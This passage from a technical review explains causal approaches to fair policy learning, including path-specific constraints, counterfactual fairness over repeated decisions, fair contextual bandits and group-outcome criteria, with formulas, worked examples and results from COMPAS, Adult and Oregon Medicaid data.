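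Changing Z and M cannot always produce a fair world. In the example above, staff visit group 1 ten points more often both with and without an earlier report, so no change in how common those reports are can make the two gaps average to zero. The correction then has to come from the new policy.

Nabi and colleagues prove that the forbidden effects remain zero when the constrained models of Z and M are combined with unconstrained models of everything else. They take this to hold for any policy, which seems too strong for the effect on reward. Suppose that race, through a forbidden path, raises the reward by one point after a visit and lowers it by one point without a visit, and that staff used to visit a random half of all families. These effects cancel in the recorded data, so its distribution needs no correction. But a policy of visiting every family would leave an effect of one point. An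 agency should therefore re-estimate the forbidden effect under the policy it has chosen.

### Learning a policy in the fair world

Nabi and colleagues adapt two standard ways of learning a policy. Q-learning works backwards from the last decision. With H for everything on record before that decision, the analyst fits

Q(h, a) = E[R | H = h, A = a]

and finds V(h), the highest value of Q(h, a) over the possible actions. V then takes the place of R in a regression for the decision before, and so on back to the start.

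These regressions include each person's real Z and M. Without them, the analyst would confuse the effects of past decisions with the reasons for them, as in the earlier example of 200 patients. Only afterwards does the analyst average Q over the values that Z and M take in the fair world. For a single decision the idea is

Q*(c, a) = Σ over z and m of p*(z, m | c) Q(c, z, m, a),

although the paper's own formula also weights by the probabilities of the recorded decisions. The policy chooses the action with the highest Q*(c, a).

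Value search estimates the value of each policy in a fixed family and keeps the policy with the highest estimate. It can use the weighting estimate from the first section. To estimate values in the fair world, the analyst replaces each person's record with several copies, each with Z and M drawn at random from the constrained models.

### The price of averaging over the mediators

A new caller to the hotline comes from the real world, where Z and M still reflect the forbidden effects. The deployed path-specific policy therefore ignores the caller's Z and M and acts on C, plus whatever happens between decisions if there are several. An unaware policy can use both C and M, even though it was the path-specific policy's designers who accepted the mediators in M. A designer who merely leaves out Z can also choose any policy that uses only C, so for real callers the best unaware policy has at least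 as high a value as the path-specific one.

Chiappa and Gillam criticize Nabi and Shpitser's averaging for discarding information about the individual. Their own method, described in the first section, keeps that information by correcting each person's mediators. They tested it on Adult, a census dataset used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, and blocked the direct effects of sex and those through marital status. The correction method reached about 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 82 per cent without constraints and the 72 per cent Nabi and Shpitser had reached by averaging. It needs a good model of how sex affects each mediator, because errors in that model leave traces of sex in the corrected values. Chiappa and Gillam added a penalty during training to remove those traces, but after prolonged training accuracy fell to 74 per cent, no better than a trivial classifier.

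Nabi and Benkeser also keep the individual's own inputs. They derive an exact formula for the fair prediction that stays closest to the unrestricted one in mean squared error. If f is the unrestricted prediction and Δ is its forbidden effect, the fair prediction is

f*(z, x) = f(z, x) − Δ × D(z, x) / σ².

D measures how much changing the prediction at (z, x) changes the forbidden effect, and σ² is the average of D². The mean squared change in predictions is Δ²/σ².

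In one example, x lies between −2 and 2, the chance of belonging to group 1 rises with x, and membership adds 0.75 to a person's prediction at any x. Giving everyone the prediction for group 0 would remove the effect, with a mean squared change of 0.28. The optimal adjustment lowers this to 0.10 by making its largest changes where few people are affected, such as for members of group 0 with a high x. The effect is then zero on average, but it stays positive near x = 0 and turns negative at both extremes. The formula also requires each person's Z at decision time, which US credit law would not allow for race or sex, whereas the averaging policy needs Z only in training.

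### Tests on synthetic data and on COMPAS

Nabi and colleagues generated 5,000 synthetic cases with two decisions each. Before any constraint, the forbidden effect on the reward was 1.918, and they limited it to between −0.1 and 0.1. In a supplementary test with one decision, they added a third learning method, g-estimation, which models how much better each action is than a reference action.

| Test and method | Unrestricted value | Path-specific value | Value of existing decisions |
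|---|---|---|---|
| Two decisions, Q-learning | 7.219 | 6.104 | 4.82 |
| Two decisions, value search | 7.622 | 6.272 | 4.82 |
| One decision, Q-learning | 1.414 | 1.189 | 0.24 |
| One decision, value search | 1.134 | 1.056 | 0.24 |
| One decision, g-estimation | 1.375 | 1.312 | 0.24 |

With two decisions, the path-specific policies kept about half of the unrestricted policies' improvement over existing decisions. With one decision, they kept 81 to 94 per cent. The size of the loss depends on the data, which the team deliberately designed to make the attribute informative about the reward, and the loss would be smaller if the attribute predicted little.

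The second application uses records of 5,278 Black and white defendants with COMPAS risk scores. The team treated everyone with a score of seven or more, 28.9 per cent of the sample, as detained. The data contain no reward, so the team invented one: −1 for detaining anyone, +1 for releasing someone who does not reoffend, and −θ for releasing someone who does. If q is the chance of reoffending, the average reward for release is (1 − q) − θq, so detention has the higher average reward when q exceeds 2/(1 + θ). This threshold is 67 per cent when θ is 2 and 50 per cent when θ is 3.

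The researchers' path-specific policy allowed race to affect detention only through prior convictions. With θ between 2 and 3, this policy differed from the unrestricted one, and both detained fewer people than decisions based on the scores. For most values of θ, the path-specific policy narrowed the racial gap in detention but did not close it. The two policies earned nearly the same reward over a range of θ but very different rewards around θ = 3, so any estimate of the reward lost by restricting the policy depends on the value of θ the researchers chose.

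Nabi and colleagues suggest that forbidding the path through prior convictions would narrow the gap further. But a policy that averages over race and prior convictions can respond only to age and sex, each of which the team reduced to two categories, so it distinguishes just four kinds of defendant. Any remaining racial gap must come from differences in age and sex between the groups.

Neither test includes an unaware policy, so the results show how much reward the constraint loses relative to using everything, but not relative to leaving out race. They also do not show how much of the loss comes from ignoring race and how much from ignoring the mediators.

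Nabi and Shpitser's earlier work compared the constraint with dropping the attribute, but for predictions rather than decisions. On COMPAS data, a model predicting reoffending was 67.8 per cent accurate without restrictions, 66.4 per cent with a limit on the direct effect of race and 64.0 per cent with race left out. On Adult, leaving out sex kept accuracy at 82 per cent, while the constraint lowered it to 72 per cent. These comparisons do not hold fairness constant. The constrained COMPAS model could still use race within a tolerance, and the Adult model without sex could still use marital status, so the forbidden effect remained.

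### Whether race and sex can be causes

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject the causal graphs on which the method rests. An arrow from sex to choice of department implies that sex exists apart from such choices and causes them. The graph also assumes modularity, meaning that one could change a single arrow while sex and its other effects stayed the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many of these supposed effects are part of what sex is as a social category.

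They compare sex with religion. Belief in the resurrection is part of what Catholicism is, not a result of being Catholic in the way that a broken window is the result of a thrown rock. If all Catholics replaced Sunday Mass with a Saturday synagogue service, it would be strange to assume that "Catholic" still meant the same thing and had the same effects on everything else.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann challenge the division of causal paths into permitted and forbidden ones. They imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes. This would be irrational and unkind, but it would not be discrimination in the usual sense, because nothing else in society depends on earlobes. Rejecting women is a different kind of wrong because sex already shapes careers, choices of subject and much else. On this account, the direct effect of sex on admission matters morally because of sex's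 indirect effects, so a designer cannot condemn one and excuse the other merely because they are separate arrows in a causal diagram.

Judea Pearl's general answer to doubts about modularity is that a model may represent an intervention nobody can carry out. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann respond that the difficulty is not practical. In their analogy, taking a hydrogen atom from a water molecule leaves a hydroxide ion, and studying the ion does not reveal the effects of water.

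A narrower defence concerns perceived race. *Testing for racial bias using inconsistent perceptions of race* (2024) compares how the same driver is treated when perceived as white and when perceived as Hispanic. Worse treatment when perceived as Hispanic suggests bias, and the comparison does not require anyone to imagine the driver with a different race and a different life. Experiments that change the name on a job application follow similar reasoning. According to *Which Effect of Race?* (2026), they must assume that the name affects decisions only through the perceptions it creates, and not, for example, because an employer dislikes its sound. The name may also change other impressions along with race, which the researcher cannot control separately.

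This defence covers only a small part of the path-specific rule. A learned policy receives race as an entry in a record. Changing that entry while X stays fixed is a clear intervention, but a policy that never responds to the change is simply an unaware policy. The path-specific rule also concerns how race affects families' records and what happens to their children, and changing a name or database entry does not reproduce those effects. The rule's supporters can still treat the graph as a working assumption about where group differences come from, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann themselves want researchers to state such assumptions openly. But the estimated effects then depend on a disputed account of race as well as on the data.

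### Who decides which routes are acceptable

Nabi and Shpitser call the choice of which causal paths to forbid "domain specific". Nabi and colleagues expect this choice to require input from policymakers, legal experts, bioethicists or the public. Someone therefore has to answer a moral question before using the method, and people with the same data may answer it differently.

People may disagree about whether a decision should use even a single input. A parent's prison record could help predict danger to a child, but it could also reflect heavier policing of one group. Nilforoshan and colleagues describe an admissions committee that accepts the effect of race through college preparation but rejects its effect through test scores, which may reflect access to coaching or cultural bias in the tests. Another committee might consider unequal preparation the greater injustice.

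Some researchers propose general criteria for which causal paths to block. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) describes a criterion that forbids the direct path and every path through a "redlining" attribute, meaning a proxy for race such as a postcode. Di Stefano, Hickey and Vasileiou (2020), in *Counterfactual fairness: removing direct effects through regularization*, forbid only the direct effect but require fair inputs to be relevant to the problem, not to predate the attribute and not to directly measure a discriminatory attribute. In a financial application where the attribute is race, they would normally accept income and reject the race of the applicant's mother. Yet income can itself reflect discrimination by employers, so people can still disagree about whether it is "relevant".

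Supporters of path-specific rules reasonably answer that the alternatives also involve choosing which routes to allow, but less openly. Unawareness allows every route through the remaining inputs, and counterfactual fairness, including its extension to repeated decisions, blocks every route. With a graph, critics can at least see which arrow to dispute, and an agency can compute the policy under several versions of the list of forbidden routes. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) adds a way to divide the total loss in accuracy among the forbidden routes, so that people who disagree about a route can see how much blocking it would reduce accuracy.

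The same flexibility lets a designer strengthen a path. Nabi and Shpitser suggest that a college could practise affirmative action by requiring race to have a minimum positive effect on admission through academic merit or extracurricular activities. Two colleges could therefore use the same graph and records, adopt opposite policies, and each satisfy its own path-specific rule. An applicant who hears that a policy meets such a rule learns little without knowing which paths it covers. Even a rule whose paths everyone accepts might not benefit the people it is meant to protect, since Nilforoshan and colleagues argue that causal constraints can leave every group worse off.

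## Counterfactual fairness in repeated decisions

Counterfactual fairness blocks every causal route from the attribute to the decision, so a designer does not have to decide which routes to allow. For a single decision, one correction may be enough, such as adding two points to the pain report of a patient whose group under-reports by two. But the counselling program makes 12 decisions for each patient, and the attribute can influence each decision in more ways than the one before.

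### How the attribute spreads through time

Write Xₜ, Aₜ and Rₜ for a patient's inputs, action and reward in week t. In the causal graph of Wang and colleagues, Z directly affects the inputs in every week. The previous week's inputs and action also affect them, and so pass on whatever effect Z had earlier. Suppose that

X₁ = U₁ − 2Z, and in later weeks Xₜ = 3 + 0.5Xₜ₋₁ − Aₜ₋₁ − Z + Uₜ.

U₁ averages 6 and the later background factors average 0. A live call (A = 1) lowers the next report by one point.

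A patient in group 1 reports 5, gets a live call, and reports 4 the next week. The first report implies U₁ is 7, so with Z = 0 the patient would have reported 7. For week 2 the equation predicts 3 + 2.5 − 1 − 1 = 3.5, and the patient reported 4, so U₂ is 0.5. With Z = 0 the second report would have been 3 + 3.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 6. One point of the two-point difference in week 2 comes directly from Z, and the other from the lower report in week 1. An analyst who switched Z in week 2 but kept the recorded 5 from week 1 would get 5 instead of 6.

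Comparing the groups' averages each week can also mislead. If staff had called everyone in group 0 and nobody in group 1, the average report in week 2 would be 5 in group 0 and 4 in group 1. This one-point gap understates the effect of Z, which lowers a patient's report by two points when the calls are the same.

### Holding past actions fixed

Let Hₜ be everything on record before the decision in week t: the attribute, the inputs so far, and the earlier actions and rewards. Wang and colleagues call a policy counterfactually fair if, for every week and every person with attribute z and history h,

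P(Aₜ(z′) = a | Hₜ = h) = P(Aₜ(z) = a | Hₜ = h) for all a and z′.

Aₜ(z′) is the action the policy would choose if the attribute were z′ but the background factors and the past actions the person received were the same as in reality.

That last condition matters if the old policy was unfair. Suppose it made a live call whenever a patient reported at least 5. A patient in group 1 reported 4 and got an automated call, but with Z = 0 would have reported 6 and got a live one. If U₂ is 0, the counterfactual report in week 2 is 6 with the automated call the patient actually got and 5 with the live call. Had the old policy chosen the automated call by coin toss, changing Z would not have changed the call, and the counterfactual report would have been 6 whether or not past actions were held fixed. So if past actions could change along with Z, the fairness of a new policy would depend on how the old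 one worked. Wang and colleagues hold past actions fixed to avoid this dependence and because nobody can undo those actions.

As a result, the definition does not require a new policy to compensate this patient for the missed call. The paper also gives a stricter definition, which requires the same action whatever past actions the person received. A policy that satisfies it cannot respond to the effects of earlier treatment, which lowers the best value it can reach. The choice between letting past actions change and holding them fixed matters mainly for people whose earlier decisions came from another policy. If a deterministic, counterfactually fair policy makes every decision from the first week, switching Z would not change any of its past actions.

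### Turning the records into fair training data

Wang and colleagues' method gives the policy a list of the inputs a person would have under each value of the attribute. In week 2, the list for the first patient above is (6, 4), where 6 is the report for Z = 0. Someone in group 0 with the same background factors and past actions would report 6 and have the same list. A policy that uses only these lists, the matching lists of rewards, and past actions is therefore counterfactually fair.

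The records contain only one entry of each list, and the preprocessing algorithm estimates the others.

1. Fit a model μ̂(x, a, z) that predicts the next inputs and the reward from the current inputs, the action and the attribute, by minimizing the mean squared error.
2. Compute each group's average inputs in the first week and its share of the population. In the example, the averages are 6 and 4, and each share is one half.
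3. For each person and each value z′, subtract the average of the person's own group from the first inputs and add the average of group z′. The patient who reported 5 gets 5 − 4 + 6 = 7 for Z = 0, so the first list is (7, 5).
4. Go forward one week at a time, using

   x̂ₜ(z′) = xₜ − μ̂(xₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, z) + μ̂(x̂ₜ₋₁(z′), aₜ₋₁, z′).

The subtraction leaves an estimate of the background factor, and the addition rebuilds the inputs for z′ from the previous week's counterfactual. For the patient, this is 4 − 3.5 + 5.5 = 6. The same formula, with rewards in place of inputs, gives the counterfactual rewards.
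5. Combine the estimates for all values of the attribute into one list, x̃ₜ.
6. Average the counterfactual rewards, weighting each by its group's share: r̃ₜ₋₁ = Σ P̂(Z = z′) r̂ₜ₋₁(z′), summed over z′.

Suppose the weekly reward averages 7 − 0.5x + 0.5a, so the model predicts a reward of 5 for the patient's first week. If the real reward was 4, one point lower, the same point is subtracted from the prediction of 4 for Z = 0. The counterfactual reward is then 3, and the average of the two rewards is 3.5. The policy is trained on this average because it cannot tell which group a patient belongs to, so the best fair policy has to do well on average over both groups. Fairness does not require the averaging, since a policy trained on the recorded rewards would still use only the lists.

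The algorithm's output has the same form as ordinary records, so standard reinforcement learning can use it. Wang and colleagues use fitted Q iteration, which estimates a function f(x̃, a): the total discounted reward from taking action a now and the best actions afterwards. It starts with an arbitrary f and computes a target for every record,

y = r̃ + γ max over a′ of f(x̃′, a′),

where x̃′ is the next week's list and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weekly discount. It then fits a new f that predicts y from x̃ and a, and repeats both steps. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 3.5 and a current estimate of 30 for the best action next week, the target is 3.5 + 27 = 30.5. After the last round, the policy chooses the action with the highest f.

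Wang and colleagues prove that this policy needs only the current list if the equations for inputs and rewards stay the same over time. Some stationary policy π(a | x̃ₜ), which applies the same rule every week, then has as high a value as any policy that uses the whole history of lists and past actions, because the next list depends on the past only through the current list and action. An analyst can therefore pool the records from all weeks to learn one rule. The theorem applies to discounted rewards that continue forever. In a program that stops after 12 weeks, the best rule may also depend on how many weeks remain.

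### What the error bounds cover

The policy learned from real data will fall short of the best fair policy. For a linear model of f, Wang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the shortfall is at most

C d L R_max ε / [λ(λ − 4dLε)(1 − γ)³] + C d R_max κ log n / [λ√n (1 − γ)³] + γᴮ R_max / (1 − γ)².

The first term comes from ε, the largest error in the estimated counterfactual inputs and rewards. The second shrinks as the number of person-weeks n grows, and the third shrinks as the number of rounds B grows. R_max is the largest possible reward, d is the number of features in the model, L limits how sharply they change, λ measures how well the records cover them, κ sets the confidence level, and C is a constant.

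The formula is more useful for showing how errors shrink than for predicting their size. The counselling trial had 207 patients over 12 weeks, so n = 2,484 person-weeks. With γ = 0.9, log n / [√n (1 − γ)³] is about 157 before multiplying by R_max and the other constants, but no policy's value can exceed 10 × R_max. More data reduces the first term only if it makes the counterfactual estimates more accurate.

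The bound also does not limit what fairness itself costs. The learned policy's total shortfall has two parts:

V(unrestricted) − V(learned) = [V(unrestricted) − V(best fair)] + [V(best fair) − V(learned)].

The first bracket is the reward loss, and the theorem bounds only the second. If the unrestricted policy has a value of 60, the best fair policy 50 and the learned policy 49, more data can recover at most 1 point of the 11-point gap between the learned and unrestricted policies.

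A separate theorem bounds how much the learned policy's action probabilities can differ when the same person appears under two values of Z. They can differ because the algorithm estimates a slightly different list in each case. The bound approaches zero as the estimates improve. It shrinks faster when the two best actions are rarely close in value, because a small error can change the decision when they are nearly tied.

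### Matching ranks instead of adding a difference

Step 4 assumes additivity: the background factor is added to the rest of the equation. Two people in the same group with the same previous inputs and action therefore receive the same correction, whatever they report now. This correction would be wrong if patients in group 1 reported only half the pain they felt, because those in severe pain would then underreport it by more than those in mild pain.

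Zhang and colleagues replace additivity with the weaker assumption that each input, and the reward, rises strictly with its own background factor. A person then has the same rank in either group, because a higher background factor always means a higher score. If F is the share of people in a given situation who score no higher than a given value,

F(xₜ | z, xₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) = F(Xₜ(z′) | z′, Xₜ₋₁(z′), aₜ₋₁).

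For example, suppose five patients in each group feel pain at levels 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. Group 0 reports these levels accurately, and group 1 reports half of each. The average reports are 6 and 3, so the additive method adds 3 points to every report from group 1.

| Felt pain | Report in group 0 | Report in group 1 | Group 1 corrected by averages | Group 1 corrected by rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
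| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 8 | 8 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 8 | 10 |

Matching by rank recovers the felt pain of all five patients in group 1, while the additive method recovers it only for the middle patient. If group 1 had under-reported by a constant amount, both methods would recover it for all five.

The algorithm of Zhang and colleagues models the quantiles, the values at each rank, for every combination of attribute, previous inputs and action. It finds a person's rank among people in the same situation, then looks up the value at that rank under z′, using the previous week's counterfactual inputs. The lists, averaged rewards and fitted Q iteration are unchanged. The method usually needs a separate set of quantile models for each input, so it takes more computation.

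Zhang and colleagues prove that additivity implies their assumption but not the reverse. Their assumption still allows only one background factor per input. Several influences can count as one if they combine into a single quantity, as heat, illness and stress might combine into a student's overall discomfort during an exam. Scores rounded to whole numbers do not strictly fit the assumption, because patients with slightly different pain can report the same score.

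Their error bounds have the same limitation as those of Wang and colleagues because they also compare the learned policy with the best fair one. But the bounds no longer rely on a constant limit on the counterfactual errors, which can build up from week to week, and they include the errors the policy makes after deployment.

### Learning while making decisions

In a contextual bandit problem, each decision concerns a new person, and the system observes only the reward of the action it chose. Earlier decisions don't affect anyone's inputs, so a designer with existing records can stop after the first-week correction in step 3. A system that starts without records has to learn which actions are fair while making decisions.

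Huang, Zhang and Wu (2021), in *Achieving Counterfactual Fairness for Causal Bandit*, study this problem for online recommendations. Their rule concerns rewards instead of actions. For a customer with inputs x, the expected reward may change by at most τ if the attribute changes:

|E[R(π, z) | x] − E[R(π, z′) | x]| ≤ τ.

For each policy, the F-UCB algorithm computes an upper confidence bound on this difference, which is the largest value still plausible given the data. It excludes every policy whose bound exceeds the fairness threshold τ, then chooses the remaining policy with the highest plausible reward.

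Regret is the total reward lost relative to a benchmark policy. Huang and colleagues prove that, after T customers, the regret is at most of order

√(|W|T) / (τ − Δ₀),

ignoring logarithmic factors. |W| is the number of combinations of the variables that the causal graph identifies as sufficient for predicting reward. Δ₀ is the largest difference in expected reward under some policy that always satisfies the rule. The bound becomes useless as Δ₀ approaches τ.

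The paper's benchmark is the best policy, fair or not, but the result cannot hold in general for that benchmark. If the best unfair policy earned 0.1 more per customer than the best fair one, a system that always obeyed the fairness rule would earn at least 0.1 × T less over T customers, and this gap eventually exceeds any multiple of √T. The proof works if the benchmark is the best fair policy, so this theorem does not bound the reward lost to fairness either.

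The paper's simulations give some indication of how much reward is lost by following the fairness rule. In an email campaign with gender as the sensitive attribute, F-UCB made no unfair decisions in 5,000 rounds with τ = 0.1, while three methods without the rule made between 3,030 and 3,473. Tightening τ from 0.5 to 0.1 raised F-UCB's regret from 314 to 392, an increase of about 0.016 per recommendation. On a second dataset, which combines census records with YouTube videos, a method designed for fairness between groups made 2,053 decisions that broke the individual fairness rule. Its regret was about 250, compared with 361 for F-UCB.

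*Causal Logistic Bandits with Counterfactual Fairness Constraints* (Chen, Tian and Quinn, 2025) covers yes-or-no rewards, using a method that adjusts a penalty for unfairness as it learns. It proves that regret and the total violation of the fairness limit both grow more slowly than the number of people, T, so their averages per person tend to zero. A variant has zero cumulative violation, but its regret bound is slightly larger.

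Huh, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Regret for Causal Logistic Bandits with Counterfactual Fairness*, show that guarantees of this kind require the observed rewards to carry information about everything that determines the counterfactual ones. By their account, Chen and colleagues omitted this condition. If every customer so far belongs to group 1, for example, their rewards may provide no information about what they would have received in group 0. Huh and colleagues construct two situations that produce identical data but have different best fair actions. For any policy, expected regret and violations add up to at least T/8 in at least one of these situations.

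Even when the condition holds, learning can be slow. After m rounds of random choices, the remaining error per decision is of order 1/√m, so the total loss over T decisions is roughly m + T/√m. Choosing m of order T^(2/3) minimizes this loss, which is then also of order T^(2/3). For a million customers, T^(2/3) is 10,000, whereas √T is 1,000. Huh and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate in the hardest cases, where only a low-reward action reveals whether a high-reward action is fair. In their experiments, some competing methods had negative regret because they chose unfair actions that earned more than the best fair one.

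*A Causal Decomposition Approach for Fair Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits*, by Chen, Tian and Quinn, separately measures direct effects, indirect effects and spurious associations, which arise from common causes. *Towards Fair Sequential Decision-Making*, an abstract on the same approach, reports that regret and violations grow slowly. Unlike F-UCB's bound, this result does not require a policy that satisfies the limits with some margin. According to Huh and colleagues, the later work's condition on the data is stronger than necessary because it requires each action on its own to supply all the information.

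### When the data allow several counterfactuals

A counterfactual is unidentifiable when the data and the causal assumptions are compatible with more than one answer, and more data cannot settle which is right. According to *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025), counterfactual probabilities are usually unidentifiable, even when the analyst knows the true causal graph. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) gives the simplest case as the probability that an outcome would occur under one value of a variable but not under another.

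Suppose half of each group passes a test, and a college admits everyone who passes. Switching the attribute might change nobody's result, or it might reverse everybody's. The records would look the same in both cases, but the policy's counterfactual discordance would be 0 in the first and 1 in the second. Wang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues obtain a single value by assuming how background factors work. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their assumption might be testable, but only if the background factor has a plausible meaning and analysts can estimate it from the data.

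Without such an assumption, an analyst can sometimes calculate a range. Huang and colleagues use two results that Wu, Zhang and Wu published in 2019. If Z affects none of a person's other inputs, the counterfactual reward is identifiable: it is the average reward of people in the other group with the same inputs and action. If Z does affect some inputs, call those b and the remaining ones c. In the simplest case, the expected reward under z′ lies between

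min over b of E[R | z′, b, c, a] and max over b of E[R | z′, b, c, a].

The range covers every possible b because nobody knows which value the person would have had. Suppose that, after a live call, patients in group 0 have an average reward of 5 with mild pain, 4 with moderate pain and 2 with severe pain. A patient in group 1 reports mild pain and has an expected reward of 4.5 after a call. If Z were 0, this patient's expected reward could be anywhere from 2 to 5, a change of −2.5 to +0.5. If τ is 1, we cannot tell from the data whether the call satisfies the rule. A cautious system would withhold the call even though it may be fair, while a permissive one would risk making an unfair call.

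*PC-Fairness* (2019) makes such ranges as narrow as the assumptions allow by finding the smallest and largest effects among all causal models that fit both the graph and the data. The two are equal when the effect is identifiable. With repeated decisions, uncertainty also carries forward. In the equations for weekly pain, half of the uncertainty about one week's counterfactual report carries over to the next week's report, where new uncertainty is added.

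### Why the deployed policy needs the attribute

After deployment, the policy of Wang and colleagues has to update its estimate of each patient's list every week. It combines the new inputs with the previous list and action, so it has to store that list and action. It also needs Z, because step 4 subtracts the prediction for the patient's own group. A first report of 4 gives the list (4, 2) in group 0 and (6, 4) in group 1, so the policy cannot compute the right list without Z.

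Zhang and colleagues' method also needs the attribute, because a report's rank depends on the group. Neither policy is therefore unaware, and US credit law would bar a lender from using race or sex this way.

The correction also depends on the attribute being recorded accurately. If the records wrongly place a patient from group 1 in group 0, a first report of 4 stays at 4 instead of rising to 6. A patient in group 0 who knew how the system worked could claim to belong to group 1 and have two points added.

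A designer who cannot collect Z can still achieve counterfactual fairness by using only inputs that Z does not affect, as Kusner and colleagues proposed. These inputs need no correction, and the policy is also unaware. In the counselling trial, however, the inputs were weekly scores for pain and for how much it interfered with daily life. If Z affects both scores, the policy could use neither, so it would have no current information about the patient and could do no better than treat everyone alike.

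## The case for targeting group outcomes instead

Unawareness and the causal rules mostly govern how a policy reaches its decisions. A third approach is to judge a policy by what happens to each group afterwards, because the same decision may lead to different results for different people. Bian and colleagues give the example of a job-training program that admits two groups at equal rates. Some participants cannot finish because they lack transport, have to care for relatives or run short of money. If these problems are more common in one group, fewer of its members will find jobs.

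Frauen, Melnychuk and Feuerriegel (2023) construct an extreme case in *Fair Off-Policy Learning from Observational Data*, in which a lender decides who gets a student loan. The reward is the student's expected change in salary, from −1 for a fall to 1 for a rise. Women make up 20 per cent of applicants, and half of each sex has high grades. Without a loan, the reward is 0 for men with high grades and 1 for everyone else. With a loan, it is 1 for men with high grades, −1 for women with high grades and 0 for everyone else.

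| Who gets a loan | Women's average reward | Men's average reward | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only men with high grades | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Everyone with high grades | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| A random third of those with high grades | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Lending to everyone with high grades treats men and women alike, but it reduces women's average reward to zero. Lending only to men with high grades gives both sexes the same result and earns the most. The random third treats both sexes equally and gives them equal results, but both do worse than in the first row. The numbers are artificial, but the same conflict can arise wherever two groups respond differently to an action.

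### Capping the gap or pricing it

Let V₀(π) and V₁(π) be the average rewards of groups 0 and 1 when π chooses the actions. A designer can put a cap on the gap between them:

maximize V(π) subject to |V₀(π) − V₁(π)| ≤ α.

Frauen and colleagues call this envy-free fairness. The designer can instead put a price on the gap:

maximize V(π) − λ|V₀(π) − V₁(π)|.

With λ = 0.5, the designer will give up as much as half a point of average reward to narrow the gap by one point. A penalty weighted by λ limits the reward given up for each point but does not guarantee how many points the gap will shrink. A cap guarantees that the gap stays within a set limit, but it may require giving up a lot of reward, and sometimes no available policy can meet it. Frauen and colleagues train their policies with the penalty, so a designer who wants a particular cap has to try several values of λ.

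They also study max-min fairness, which maximizes the average reward of whichever group does worse. They prove that this goal does not change the best policy if the policy can use Z freely, because the unrestricted policy already makes the best decisions for each group separately. The proof assumes that the groups do not compete for a limited supply. If a clinic had only 50 live calls a week, more calls for one group would mean fewer for the other, and max-min could lead to a different policy.

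The team therefore combines max-min with a form of equal treatment stricter than unawareness. One neural network condenses X into a summary and is penalized during training when a second network can predict Z from it. The policy uses only this summary. The results below are from 3,000 simulated loan applications and use regression to estimate value.

| Policy | Overall | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
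| Unrestricted | 1.24 | 0.74 | 1.46 |
| Equal treatment | 1.02 | 0.01 | 1.45 |
| Equal treatment, gap priced at 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| Equal treatment, max-min | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Equal treatment doubled the outcome gap, from 0.72 to 1.44, and almost all of the loss fell on group 0. Max-min closed the gap, but it only returned group 0 to its level under the unrestricted policy, and it halved group 1's average reward. The penalized version depended heavily on the estimation method. With weighting instead of regression, group 0 reached only 0.32.

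The differences were much smaller in real data. In 2008 Oregon held a lottery among low-income adults for places in Medicaid, a public health insurance program. Frauen and colleagues used 24,646 records to learn who should get coverage to reduce out-of-pocket spending on care. The unrestricted policy had an estimated value of 0.101 for men and 0.165 for women. Equal treatment lowered these to 0.093 and 0.160, and penalizing the gap with a weight of 0.3 changed neither figure. Max-min gave 0.100 and 0.157, so it narrowed the gap without making men better off than under the unrestricted policy. Differences this small are within the variation between training runs.

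### What the available actions can change

Gultchin, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Pragmatic Fairness*, ask how far a decision maker can reduce disparity with the actions actually on offer. They split the expected reward into three terms:

E[R | a, z, x] = f(z, x) + g(a, z, x) + h(a, x).

No decision can change f. The term h is an effect of the action that does not depend on the attribute, and g covers the ways in which the attribute alters the action's effect. Their "moderation-breaking" constraint limits the difference in g between groups:

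(E[g_π(z, X) | Z = z] − E[g_π(z′, X) | Z = z′])² ≤ ε for all z and z′.

Here g_π is the average of g over the actions that π chooses, and ε is a tolerance. A policy can satisfy the constraint and still leave a large outcome gap, because the constraint does not cover f.

The constraint also depends on how the analyst divides the reward among the three terms. Suppose the share of students who sit a college entrance exam averages 60 + 4a in schools of group 0 and 50 + 2a in schools of group 1, where a is funding. If the analyst sets h = 4a, then g is 0 in group 0 and −2a in group 1, and with ε = 0 the schools in group 1 can receive no funding. If h = 2a, then g is 2a in group 0 and 0 in group 1, and group 0 can receive none. If the analyst instead puts the whole effect of funding into g, as the paper does for yes-or-no actions, the constraint requires 4a₀ = 2a₁, so group 1 gets twice as much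 funding as group 0. All three divisions fit the data equally well. Gultchin and colleagues also warn that a fitted g might absorb the other two terms, although they did not see this happen. A designer should therefore choose the division before fitting the model and be ready to defend it.

Their second constraint, equal benefit, compares the new policy with the old one. The gain from the change must have the same distribution in every group:

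P(R_new − R_old ≤ t | Z = z) = P(R_new − R_old ≤ t | Z = z′) for all t.

Requiring that any improvement be shared equally between groups preserves the existing gap. This suits a designer who considers the existing differences justified, such as tax advantages for working mothers, or who can do little about them, such as the maker of a health app whose younger users respond better to updates.

Nobody lives under both policies at once, so each person's gain cannot be calculated from the records. Gultchin and colleagues assume that the rewards under the two policies follow bell curves and calculate the range of possible values for the share of people who gain nothing or lose. Suppose the average gain is 1 and each reward has a variance of 1. The share is zero if a person's two rewards are perfectly positively correlated, because everyone then gains exactly 1, and 31 per cent if they are perfectly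 negatively correlated. The method makes the limits of this range equal across groups, but the groups' actual shares could still differ.

The team tested the first constraint on two datasets. One covered New York City public schools, grouped by whether most of their students were white, with funding levels and results that the team generated. The other came from a program for premature babies with low birth weight, where the action was the number of days in the program, the reward was a cognitive score at age three, and the attribute was the mother's race. In both, more of the white group received smaller allocations under a tight constraint. Loosening it raised the average reward, mostly for that group. Leaving out Z did not change the reward or the constrained quantity.

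On the school data, requiring equal benefit hardly reduced reward. However, only 7 per cent of the 345 schools had a white majority, so the estimates for that group are based on about 24 schools.

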